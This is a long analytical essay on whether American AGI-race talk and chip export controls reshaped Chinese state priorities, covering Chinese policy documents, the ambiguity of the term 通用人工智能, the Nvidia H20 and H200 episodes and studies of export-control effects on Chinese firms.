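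Ministries have similar incentives. A science ministry that is losing influence can ask for money to help hospitals, but so can the health ministry. The science ministry is one of the few departments that can argue for money on the grounds that the Americans have a national AI strategy and China doesn't. Official documents are no more reliable as a guide to what officials believe, because their drafters have to satisfy many departments. Creemers thought that several passages of the 2017 plan were there only to placate parts of the bureaucracy.

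Tan's lecture has the same ambiguity. After listing ways China trailed the United States, he called for stronger basic research, which his own academy carries out. But he also warned the lawmakers about exaggeration. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, he said, local governments and investors had "swarmed like bees" into AI, and some organisations had overhyped it to seek "improper benefits". So at least some people in power have been told to discount alarming or exciting claims about AI, which makes it harder for American boasts to have much effect.

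If a ministry wins a bigger budget by citing an American threat that it privately doubts, China's commitment to AI still grows, and Americans may well notice. Glaser described this kind of shift between factions. The American threat matters much less if the ministry would have got the money anyway by talking about hospitals or factories.

Chinese scientists who want to build AGI seem to have other arguments. According to Qian, state-backed laboratories justify their AGI research by linking it to "AI+", the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy, and academics publish reports on what AGI could do for manufacturing, public data and science.

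## What Chinese policy documents say about AGI

If American talk of AGI has led the Chinese state to give AGI a higher priority, there should be some sign of this in the documents the state uses to direct ministries and provinces. The main ones are the State Council's 2017 plan, a Politburo statement of April 2023, a Politburo study session of April 2025, the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 and the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026. They can be hard to interpret because the Chinese phrase for AGI has two meanings.

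### A phrase with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". Chinese writers use this term for two things that English speakers can distinguish: general-purpose AI, a tool with many uses, and artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.

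An official who finds the phrase 通用人工智能 in a directive could reasonably take it to mean chatbots already on sale or something much more ambitious. In April 2025, CCID, a research institute under China's industry ministry, described the state of the 通用人工智能 industry by giving figures for the world market in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT (CCID 2025). Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who used to work at the University of California, Los Angeles, has the more ambitious meaning in mind. He returned to China in September 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and in 2024 he and his team presented Tong Tong, an artificial "little girl", according to a brochure about the institute.

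### From the 2017 plan to "AI Plus"

The State Council sent its 2017 plan to every province and ministry, which gave it great authority. The phrase 通用人工智能 appears in it only once, as one of dozens of topics, in a box on basic research that calls for mathematical models and theories of it. Another passage of the Chinese text calls for systems combining people and machines whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed human intelligence. Qian thinks the phrase can safely be read as general-purpose AI. That seems too confident, since the box lists unsolved theoretical problems and a researcher applying for a grant could easily have taken the phrase to mean AGI.

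The plan's numerical targets were for industry. The 2030 target, in DigiChina's translation, was a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan gave no total for government spending, and most of the money was expected to come from companies and investors. It also announced a major national AI research project. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published a fictional debate about AGI between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic put spending on that project at only $300 million, spread over dozens of small studies.

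In April 2023 the Politburo, which outranks the State Council, stressed the development of 通用人工智能 and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to ChinaTalk, China's top leaders had not used the term before. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, and the believer argues that the leaders must have discussed human-level AI because everyone else was discussing it. The sceptic responds with a commentary published a couple of months later in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. Its author referred to the Politburo meeting and explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, in contrast to specialised AI. Party media often explain the leadership's announcements, so the commentary is fairly good evidence of how officials were supposed to understand the term.

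The funding that followed was modest. The industry ministry made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. Its projects were to build data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, by 2025. By then, American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also announced programmes to pool computing power and data. These were the first Chinese policies specifically on general-purpose AI, but their details mostly concerned health care, government services and self-driving cars.

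Zheng Nanning's lecture to the Politburo in April 2025 may have brought AGI to the leaders' attention again. According to Qian, Zheng thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive the physical and social world, act in it and adapt to it. He may well have described it this way to the Politburo, but the Party doesn't normally publish these lectures. In his published remarks at the session, Xi emphasised self-reliance and practical applications. A study session has no budget, so it matters mainly through the documents that follow.

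The next major document, the "AI Plus" opinions that the State Council issued in August 2025, was about applications. It again went to every province and ministry. The State Council called for AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for more than 70 percent of potential users to have adopted AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030.

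The opinions do not mention AGI, as Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, pointed out at Davos in January 2026. He said the government understood the importance of AGI but had put more emphasis on spreading AI through the economy, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI* describes the adoption figures as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts, not as real quotas. Local officials have noticed the signal, and in July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal Government's AI plan, *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, repeated the 90 percent goal and added a target of 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the city's "smart economy".

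### Half a sentence in the five-year plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) is the most authoritative of these texts to mention AGI in any form. One sentence in its chapter on computing power, algorithms and data encourages work on multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), AI agents, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and swarm intelligence. The same sentence ends with a call to explore pathways to 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence).

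Translators have rendered the Chinese term differently in English. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) uses "artificial general intelligence", while Euclera's translation of the whole plan uses "general AI". Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, prefers "general-purpose AI" in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). Xinhua's choice deserves some weight because it is a state agency, but its translator may have just used the standard English equivalent.

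Qian argues that the plan's own wording shows that 通用人工智能 doesn't mean only general-purpose models. The plan's next sentence calls for developing 通用大模型, or general-purpose large models, alongside models for particular industries. If the two terms meant the same thing, the drafters would have named it twice.

This is a good argument, but it isn't conclusive. In 通用大模型 the word 通用 plainly means "general-purpose", since the document contrasts these models with models for one industry, and it would be a little odd for the word to change its meaning from one sentence to the next. General-purpose AI could also be a broad category that includes large models. The verb "explore" is better evidence for Qian's reading. Today's chatbots are already on sale, so the drafters probably had something more advanced in mind when they wrote about exploring pathways. That doesn't show that they meant human-level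 AI, let alone the superintelligence of Aschenbrenner's essays.

The five-year plan gives AGI less than half a sentence in about 140 pages, according to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on an online forum. The post takes this as a sign that the drafters don't understand what AGI would mean. Costigan instead infers that Beijing sees AGI as a worthwhile goal for the longer term, since the government's annual work report, which came out at the same time, didn't mention it.

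Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is true only if the line in the 2017 plan doesn't count. A second passage in the new plan may also be about AGI. In Euclera's translation, the brain science item in a list of research priorities includes a promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a firmer verb than "explore", but the rest of the item is about how the brain works and how to treat its diseases, and the drafters gave no details of the system.

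The call to explore AGI has no budget, deadline or responsible agency. Other parts of the plan would help anyone trying to build AGI, including support for AI chips, new model designs and bigger national computing hubs. The government will also study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. But all of this would be just as useful for putting AI into factories and hospitals. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in the same DigiChina forum, counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan against six in the previous one. The state has made AI a much higher priority since 2021, and AGI is a very small part of that change.

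### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric with Cave in 2018, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote the best-known argument that China was not racing to build AGI, published in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and saw large language models as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough to reach it. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that there was a race to AGI, but that it was among American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to justify their speed.

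Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the danger at greater length in *The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race*. If Americans keep insisting that both countries are racing towards AGI, Chinese leaders may conclude that they should start. He also calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely, in a passage quoted by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. This makes his warning more serious, because Chinese leaders who came to share that view would have a strong reason to race. It also gives American hawks a reason to worry about China even if it isn't racing yet.

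ChinaTalk's editors judged that the sceptic had won their debate with the believer, especially on government policy. They found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, about $28 billion a year, at an event attended by every major economic ministry. Its chairman called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". The believer sees this as clear evidence of commitment. The sceptic replies that the money is also for robotics, new materials and biological manufacturing, and that state banks rarely make risky bets. Alibaba's plan to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI hardware over three years came to about $17.5 billion a year, far less than the $77.8 billion Amazon alone spent in 2024.

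Chinese companies have less access to advanced chips, so low spending doesn't prove low ambition. A sceptic would answer that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centres that often stood partly idle. On this view, someone would have tried to gather the chips in one place if investors or officials had believed that AGI was close.

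### The case that the deployment plans are misleading

The heads of several Chinese laboratories have said openly that they want AGI. "Our destination is AGI," said Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), argued that because wages make up half of the world's economic output, a machine that could do most of what people do would create the world's largest industry. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry more interested in efficiency, adoption and robots. Qian thinks there are too many such people to call them exceptions, and also names the heads of MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and several state-backed scientists.

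In 2026 the critics gained another argument. According to a second article in The Wire China, the strong performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 shocked people who had thought Chinese laboratories were not aiming for the frontier. The article blames this mistake on analysts who read Beijing's emphasis on deployment as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled", meaning not convinced that AGI is coming soon.

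The models are good evidence about the laboratories but weaker evidence about the state, because a government that only wanted AI in factories would also want excellent models. Liang's ambitions were publicly known when he met Premier Li Qiang to discuss the government's 2025 work report. The published report mentioned "AI Plus", the wide use of large models, and phones and computers with AI in them. It gave little sign that Li had come to share Liang's interest in AGI.

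Qian raises a more difficult problem for anyone who relies on official documents, which is that Chinese organisations may not use American terms for similar work. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that records how AI agents use tools and uses those records to train the model. It also reported that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Americans would probably call both cases early steps towards recursive self-improvement, but neither organisation used the term. The Shanghai institute presented its work as a contribution to "AI Plus".

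Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. Automating research is useful whatever one believes about AGI, and Chinese scientists have little reason to describe it in Silicon Valley's terms. But if the state can fund this work without mentioning AGI in a plan, a count of mentions will understate what China is doing.

The two camps disagree partly because they mean different things by "China". Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, in competition with American companies and one another. The central government wants AI used throughout the economy and supports some AGI research but, as far as public documents show, has not organised a race to build it. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which fits the documents well.

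### AGI with a body

Many Chinese scientists also have a different idea of what AGI is and how to reach it. The leading American laboratories mostly count on recursive self-improvement inside data centres, whereas Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, describes a loop that runs through the physical world. Engineers first build a "brain" that understands language and images and predicts what will happen next, then give it hands and feet. The machine acts, learns from the difference between its prediction and the result, and repeats.

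Zhang Bo, who pioneered this kind of research at Tsinghua University in the 1980s, expects AI to progress from talking with people to acting in virtual worlds, and then in the physical one. He thinks real intelligence can't be separated from a body and its surroundings. Wu argues that a model trained on existing text can learn only what people have already expressed, whereas a machine working in the world keeps producing new information. Local governments have paid for training camps where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, often with people controlling them remotely.

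Qian calls this a bottom-up movement because the ideas come from scientists rather than the leadership, in contrast to the Manhattan Project that American commissioners proposed. Beijing supports robots largely because the workforce is shrinking, and a scientist who thinks robots are the way to AGI can apply for the same money. The theory also suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips, because if the physical world is the bottleneck, American data centres are a smaller advantage than they appear. This may make the theory attractive regardless of whether it is true, but Qian points out that the American theory is just as convenient for companies with plenty of chips.

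Not everyone in China agrees. DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots, and Z.ai treats coding agents as central despite its chief executive's remarks about hands and feet. Still, the idea has reached official think tanks. In a January 2026 report, the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology describes models that improve through contact with the real world and expects robots to bring AI out of the "world of bits".

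Qian sees the scientists' influence in the five-year plan's list of technologies, and notes that Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua had talked about swarm intelligence in a 2025 speech on AGI. But the State Council had already made swarm intelligence, under the same Chinese name, a main research area in its 2017 plan. The drafters may have listened to the scientists in 2025 or just carried over an old priority.

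Lu Chuanying, a scholar at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, gives a different Chinese account in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). Lu says that the United States follows a "model-centric path", in which a few large companies try to reach AGI by improving their models, while China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path". On the Chinese path, the state builds computing networks, opens up data and finds uses for AI across the economy, so that general abilities accumulate without relying on any single technique. Lu thinks this path is steadier but admits that it is expensive to coordinate and that nobody can predict when it will produce a breakthrough.

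Lu also writes that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". Lu wrote this in June 2026, three months after Xinhua reported that China would explore paths to "artificial general intelligence" under the five-year plan. Lu may have overlooked the plan's half-sentence on AGI, or may read it as Costigan does. Either way, a Chinese specialist writing for foreigners did not regard the plan as a commitment to AGI.

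Lu is much less cautious about American documents. The article traces America's preparations for AGI to the Obama White House's 2016 report and treats Trump's *Winning the Race* as part of the same effort, although the White House defined winning as having the largest AI ecosystem. If officials in Beijing read American policy as Lu does, they see a long-standing national drive for AGI, when Washington mostly had plans for AI in general. American readers can make the same mistake about Chinese documents that use the term 通用人工智能.

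### Did American talk change the texts?

The 2017 plan can't be a response to American politicians' talk of racing to AGI, because there was hardly any at the time. Its line on general AI (通用人工智能) shows Chinese planners were interested in the subject five years before ChatGPT. The state was also backing AGI research before Americans made AGI the goal of the AI race. Zhu founded his Beijing institute in 2020, and in 2023 it set up a state key laboratory for general AI with Peking University.

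The Politburo's statement of April 2023 is the clearest case of a change in wording after an American event, but that event was the release of a product, ChatGPT, which had surprised officials in both capitals. Aschenbrenner's essays and the congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI came more than a year later. The statement would probably have been much the same if no American politician had ever mentioned China and AI together.

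The commission had made its proposal by April 2025, so Zheng's lecture could have been part of a Chinese response. But DeepSeek had surprised the world three months earlier, which gave the Politburo a strong domestic reason to study AI. The Bank of China announced its trillion yuan in the same month that OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project. But the bank's event involved so many ministries and companies that it must have taken more than a few weeks to prepare.

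The "AI Plus" opinions are the best evidence against a strong version of the claim. The State Council left AGI out of them, even though it issued them a month after *Winning the Race*, when Americans were talking about AGI more than ever. The programme had already appeared in the government's work report in March 2024, before Aschenbrenner published his essays.

The five-year plan is the only document that fits the claim reasonably well, since it called for exploring AGI after almost two years of insistent American talk about it. That talk may have helped keep the half-sentence on AGI in the plan, but no public evidence shows that it did, and domestic sources are enough to explain its inclusion. The Politburo had already used the term in 2023, Chinese companies were openly pursuing AGI, and state-backed scientists were asking for support. The plan's language about "fierce international competition"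 also has a precedent in the 2017 plan, which called AI a new focus of international competition.

There is little sign yet of a change in spending on AGI itself. If the government builds the proposed ultra-large computing clusters, they would be the most important evidence of such a change, because their absence was one of the sceptic's main arguments in 2025. Even then, Beijing might have other reasons for building them. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society contrasts the new plan's insistence on controlling critical technologies with the milder tone of the previous plan, which China drafted before Washington restricted its access to advanced chips.

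## What chip export controls did to Chinese priorities

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. These export controls are a much better test of American influence on Beijing than speeches are, because Chinese officials can't dismiss as electioneering a policy that has cost Nvidia alone billions of dollars. If the controls didn't make AGI a higher priority for the Chinese state, American talk of winning the race to AGI probably didn't either.

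A boom in Chinese chips doesn't by itself show that the state's priorities changed. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia chips will look for Chinese ones even if nobody in the government has changed their mind.

### From one company to a whole country

The first controls targeted individual companies. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. It added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in December 2020, according to *Collateral Damage*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

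On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to China as a whole. HSToday's *The Semiconductor Sanction Paradox* describes how the rule stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips there and American toolmakers from selling their most advanced equipment. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, called the restrictions "carefully tailored" in a clip that Gorin replays in *US Export Controls on China Chips Hit 3-Year Mark, Are They Working?* According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the United States aimed to slow China's progress in advanced chips and AI and to keep the technology from the Chinese military. ChatGPT came out several weeks after the rule, so neither it nor the American talk of AGI that followed can explain the rule.

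For the next two years Nvidia and BIS kept adjusting to each other. Nvidia cut the speed of the connection between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800. In 2023 BIS restricted both chips too, and Nvidia brought out the H20. In 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data quickly, and added another 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.

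Beijing retaliated by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which foreign manufacturers need, and by using antitrust reviews to put pressure on American chip companies. It also spent more at home. Its first national chip fund, launched in 2014, had about 139 billion yuan, and its second, in 2019, had about 204 billion. The third, in May 2024, had 344 billion, slightly more than the first two put together. That year the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

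The October 2022 rule doesn't fully explain the size of the third fund. The second fund was already almost 50% larger than the first, and an advanced chip factory costs far more than it did in 2014.

### The chips that Beijing turned down

In 2025 the second Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip, which left the company with a multibillion-dollar charge for its inventory, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). In July the administration dropped new restrictions on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets, and in August it approved H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. Beijing could reasonably conclude that its countermeasures had worked, as the deterrence model predicts when a government makes concessions under pressure. Soon afterwards, the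 Congressional Research Service notes, China was reportedly pressing Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory too.

Chinese authorities raised security concerns about Nvidia's H20 chip and in effect blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust review. A government desperate for computing power would have let its companies buy as many H20s as they could.

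The same thing happened with the H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models. Washington eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, subject to a 25 percent tariff. According to CSIS, the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning to cap imports. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China, but did not explain why.

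The chips in Hong Kong were enough for six clusters of 100,000 chips each. Beijing left them there to protect the market for Chinese chips, and so gave up a great deal of computing power. That would have been very hard for leaders who believed that AGI was a few years away and that whoever built it first would dominate everyone else.

Beijing may have had other reasons to refuse the H200. It may have been holding out for better chips, since the Congressional Research Service suggests that China could use its complaints about the H20 to press for more advanced ones. It may also have feared that Washington would cut off the supply again once Chinese companies relied on it. And those companies could still legally rent Nvidia's best chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, so the refusal hurt them less than it seems. These explanations make the refusal weaker evidence that Beijing isn't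 racing, but it doesn't look like the act of a hurried government under any of them.

### Renting chips abroad

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi, BIS issued a rule to restrict such rentals. BIS (2026) called it a measure on "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", using the White House's new term for AI, and said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

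The rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 scores nearly 16,000 on this measure, so a data centre could offer Chinese customers only about 750 H200s before the rule applied. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories outside China to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers.

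The rule had more to do with a scandal in America than with news of Chinese AGI. A week earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested the department may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access, but the scandal probably explains why the administration acted days before a summit.

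China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry asked for talks and threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (2026). Xinhua repeated the American phrase "super intelligence technology" when it named the rule, but the foreign ministry complaints it reported were about trade, Chinese companies' rights and supply chains. These statements show no sign that the wording made anyone in Beijing more worried about AGI.

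Investors took the rule as bad news for Chinese chip designers. Shares in Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX fell to their lowest since the companies went public, then recovered slightly, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). These companies design chips but depend on others to make them. Biren said it had already switched to Chinese suppliers or its own technology. An analyst told Yicai that the restrictions could speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run, which would help the factories more than the designers waiting for them.

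### Did the controls create the drive for self-reliance?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the American export controls of 2022. In 2014 the government adopted a policy to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Made in China 2025, an industrial programme from the following year, set a target of meeting 70 percent of the country's chip demand from domestic production by 2025. At first, Chinese policy influenced American policy, since the Congressional Research Service lists China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry among the reasons for the controls.

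The controls seem to have sped up China's push for chip self-sufficiency. Chinese-made chips still accounted for only about 30 percent of domestic consumption by 2025, despite an estimated $150 billion of public funding, and CSIS blames weak demand. Officials had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but the companies mostly preferred foreign ones because they were better. The controls gave companies their own reason to switch, since Washington might cut off the foreign supply at any time. Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment supplied 10 to 15 percent of the home market before the controls and 35 percent in 2025, above the official target of 30 percent. TrendForce, a market research firm, expected Chinese companies to supply half of the country's AI chips in 2026.

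These shares probably exaggerate the change. When Nvidia leaves the market, the Chinese share of AI chip sales rises even if Chinese factories make no more chips. The worldwide AI boom would have increased demand for Chinese AI chips anyway, and China has been adding capacity for older kinds of chip since 2014. But the state's order to telecoms operators and its refusal of the H200 are both hard to explain without the controls. The controls probably raised the priority of a policy that was already important to Beijing, and they seem to have changed the priorities of Chinese companies even more.

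Many supporters of the controls care more about Beijing's capabilities than its priorities, and they have a reasonable case that the controls constrained those capabilities. In the short run, the controls limited how far Chinese factories could go beyond the 7-nanometre generation of chips and slowed the deployment of large AI models, as CSIS accepts. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* also describes higher costs and more uncertainty for Chinese developers. It adds that the controls may have made open models more attractive, because companies can run and adapt them themselves.

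Even the Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, has printed a similar admission. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao 2026), the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang said that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", and pointed to the cost of large training clusters. His statement is better evidence than the 9.8 percent fall in China's chip output in 2022, which CSIS cites. The October rule was in force for less than three months of that year, so it can hardly explain most of the fall.

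The controls could easily have both slowed Chinese AI and made Beijing more determined. An American official who wants a longer lead may accept a more determined rival, at least for some years, whereas someone worried about a spiral would see that determination as the main harm.

### Restricted and unrestricted companies

Economists have tried to measure how American export controls affected Chinese companies by comparing restricted companies with similar unrestricted ones. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unrestricted group from the change in the restricted group, which cancels out anything that affected both equally.

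*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an older rule that allows an unusually good comparison. In 2006 the United States proposed to restrict exports to China of 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses, but it dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. The paper compares Chinese firms that had been importing the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's imports of the restricted goods from America fell by 89.5 percent, while their spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, patent applications in related technologies more than quadrupled.

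The comparison is imperfect. Officials dropped goods partly because the goods had less military value, and the firms that bought them may have differed in other ways. It also predates the AI controls by 15 years. But the extra research came mostly from firms the state didn't own, which suggests that export controls can stimulate Chinese innovation without much help from Beijing.

Studies of the Entity List disagree, but two report increases in R&D. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that publicly traded manufacturers raised their R&D intensity by 16.58 percent in the year after Washington listed them. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers 2017 to 2022, finds more R&D and more patents.

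World Bank economists, however, found a decline in patenting. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) matched each firm added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with a firm in the same sector that had a similar patent record. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 percent, or 14.0 percent after adjusting for how often later patents cited them. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Losing these collaborators may have affected the firms more than losing American parts.

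One reason for the disagreement may be the choice of measure. R&D intensity usually means R&D as a share of revenue, so it can rise even when R&D spending falls, if revenue falls faster. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used financial data from 2012 to 2024 and found that listing cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, but had no significant effect on solvency. Suppose a firm spends 10 million yuan on R&D out of revenue of 100 million. If its revenue falls to 42 million and it halves its R&D, its R&D intensity rises from 10 percent to about 12 percent. This can explain only part of the disagreement, because some studies also find more patents, and the large fall in revenue may not apply to the publicly traded firms in the other samples.

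Companies can also move their research elsewhere. Huawei sold its Honor phone business in November 2020 and reportedly transferred some of its research teams with it, and the US government did not put Honor on the list. Albertson and colleagues could not observe such moves systematically. A study that counts only the listed firm's patents would record them as a loss to Chinese innovation, even though the same engineers were working at another Chinese company.

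The evidence on suppliers is more consistent. Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in patents in the fields that supply the sanctioned ones. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that shares in Chinese suppliers gained 3.48 percent relative to what the market would predict after the United States sanctioned their customers, while shares in American suppliers lost 2.93 percent. State-owned companies led the increase in Chinese innovation in that study, whereas private companies had led it after 2007. This may reflect a larger role for the state, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

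The damage to knowledge flows between the two countries was also fairly narrow, at least before the 2022 rule. In *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted patent applications from 2015 to 2020 into more than 39,000 technical fields. They found no significant effect overall, but highly significant falls in a limited number of fields. These tended to rely heavily on basic science and to be fields where China was already close behind.

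None of this shows whether the controls changed the Chinese state's priorities, and the usual method, comparing restricted firms with unrestricted ones, is badly suited to finding out. If Beijing responds to the controls by funding every chip company in the country, both groups benefit equally and the comparison cancels out the effect. The chip funds, the order to telecoms operators and the refusal of the H200 are better evidence, even though researchers can't run a regression on them.

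### More chips are not more AGI

There is fairly good evidence that the controls made chips a higher priority for the Chinese state, but much less that they did the same for AGI. Chips go into phones, cars, weapons and telephone exchanges, and China has replaced foreign ones most visibly among the older types, which are of little use for training the largest AI models. Removing American chips from a telecoms network, for example, does not bring AGI closer.

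The controls may even have pushed China further towards deploying AI and made AGI a lower priority by comparison. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, but a company can run an existing model, which is called inference, on fewer and weaker ones. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the Global Times that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could already handle many inference tasks. Xiang thought China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available. A country in this position has good reason to prefer the "AI Plus" programme to an AGI race it expects to lose.

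Export controls could also make China more likely to pursue AGI later. Scarcity gives Beijing a reason to gather its best chips in a few large clusters, a step the Five-Year Plan proposes to study. A strong domestic chip industry would also make a future drive for AGI much easier, even if officials had built that industry for phones and cars.

On chips, at least, the two governments seem to have driven each other on. China set out to replace foreign technology, Washington restricted its access, Chinese companies and officials tried harder, and Washington tightened the restrictions again. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate American rules. This is the closest thing to a spiral in the record so far, but it could have happened without any speeches about AGI. Each government also understood the other's aims fairly well, since China did want to do without American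 chips and the United States was trying to hold China back.

Beijing's response to the November rule may soon make its priorities clearer. Chinese companies now face limits on renting chips abroad, so refusing the H200s in Hong Kong will hurt them more than before. If Beijing still keeps the chips out, it must care more about self-reliance than about maximizing computing power in the next year or two. Letting them in would suggest more urgency about AI, though not necessarily about AGI, because the H200 is also very good at running chatbots.

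## How Chinese AI progress raises American attention

In 2017, the State Council promised that China would lead the world in AI by 2030, and within four months Eric Schmidt was warning Washington about the plan. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he chaired, wrote in its final report in March 2021 that it took seriously China's ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade, and that America was not prepared to compete.

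They responded to the Chinese deadline by proposing American ones. They wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025, and federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted American chipmaking to stay two generations ahead of China's, and proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly restrict China's access to chipmaking machines. Federal research spending never came close to the proposed level, but the chip proposals were much more successful. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the chip industry, and that October the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines for making them.

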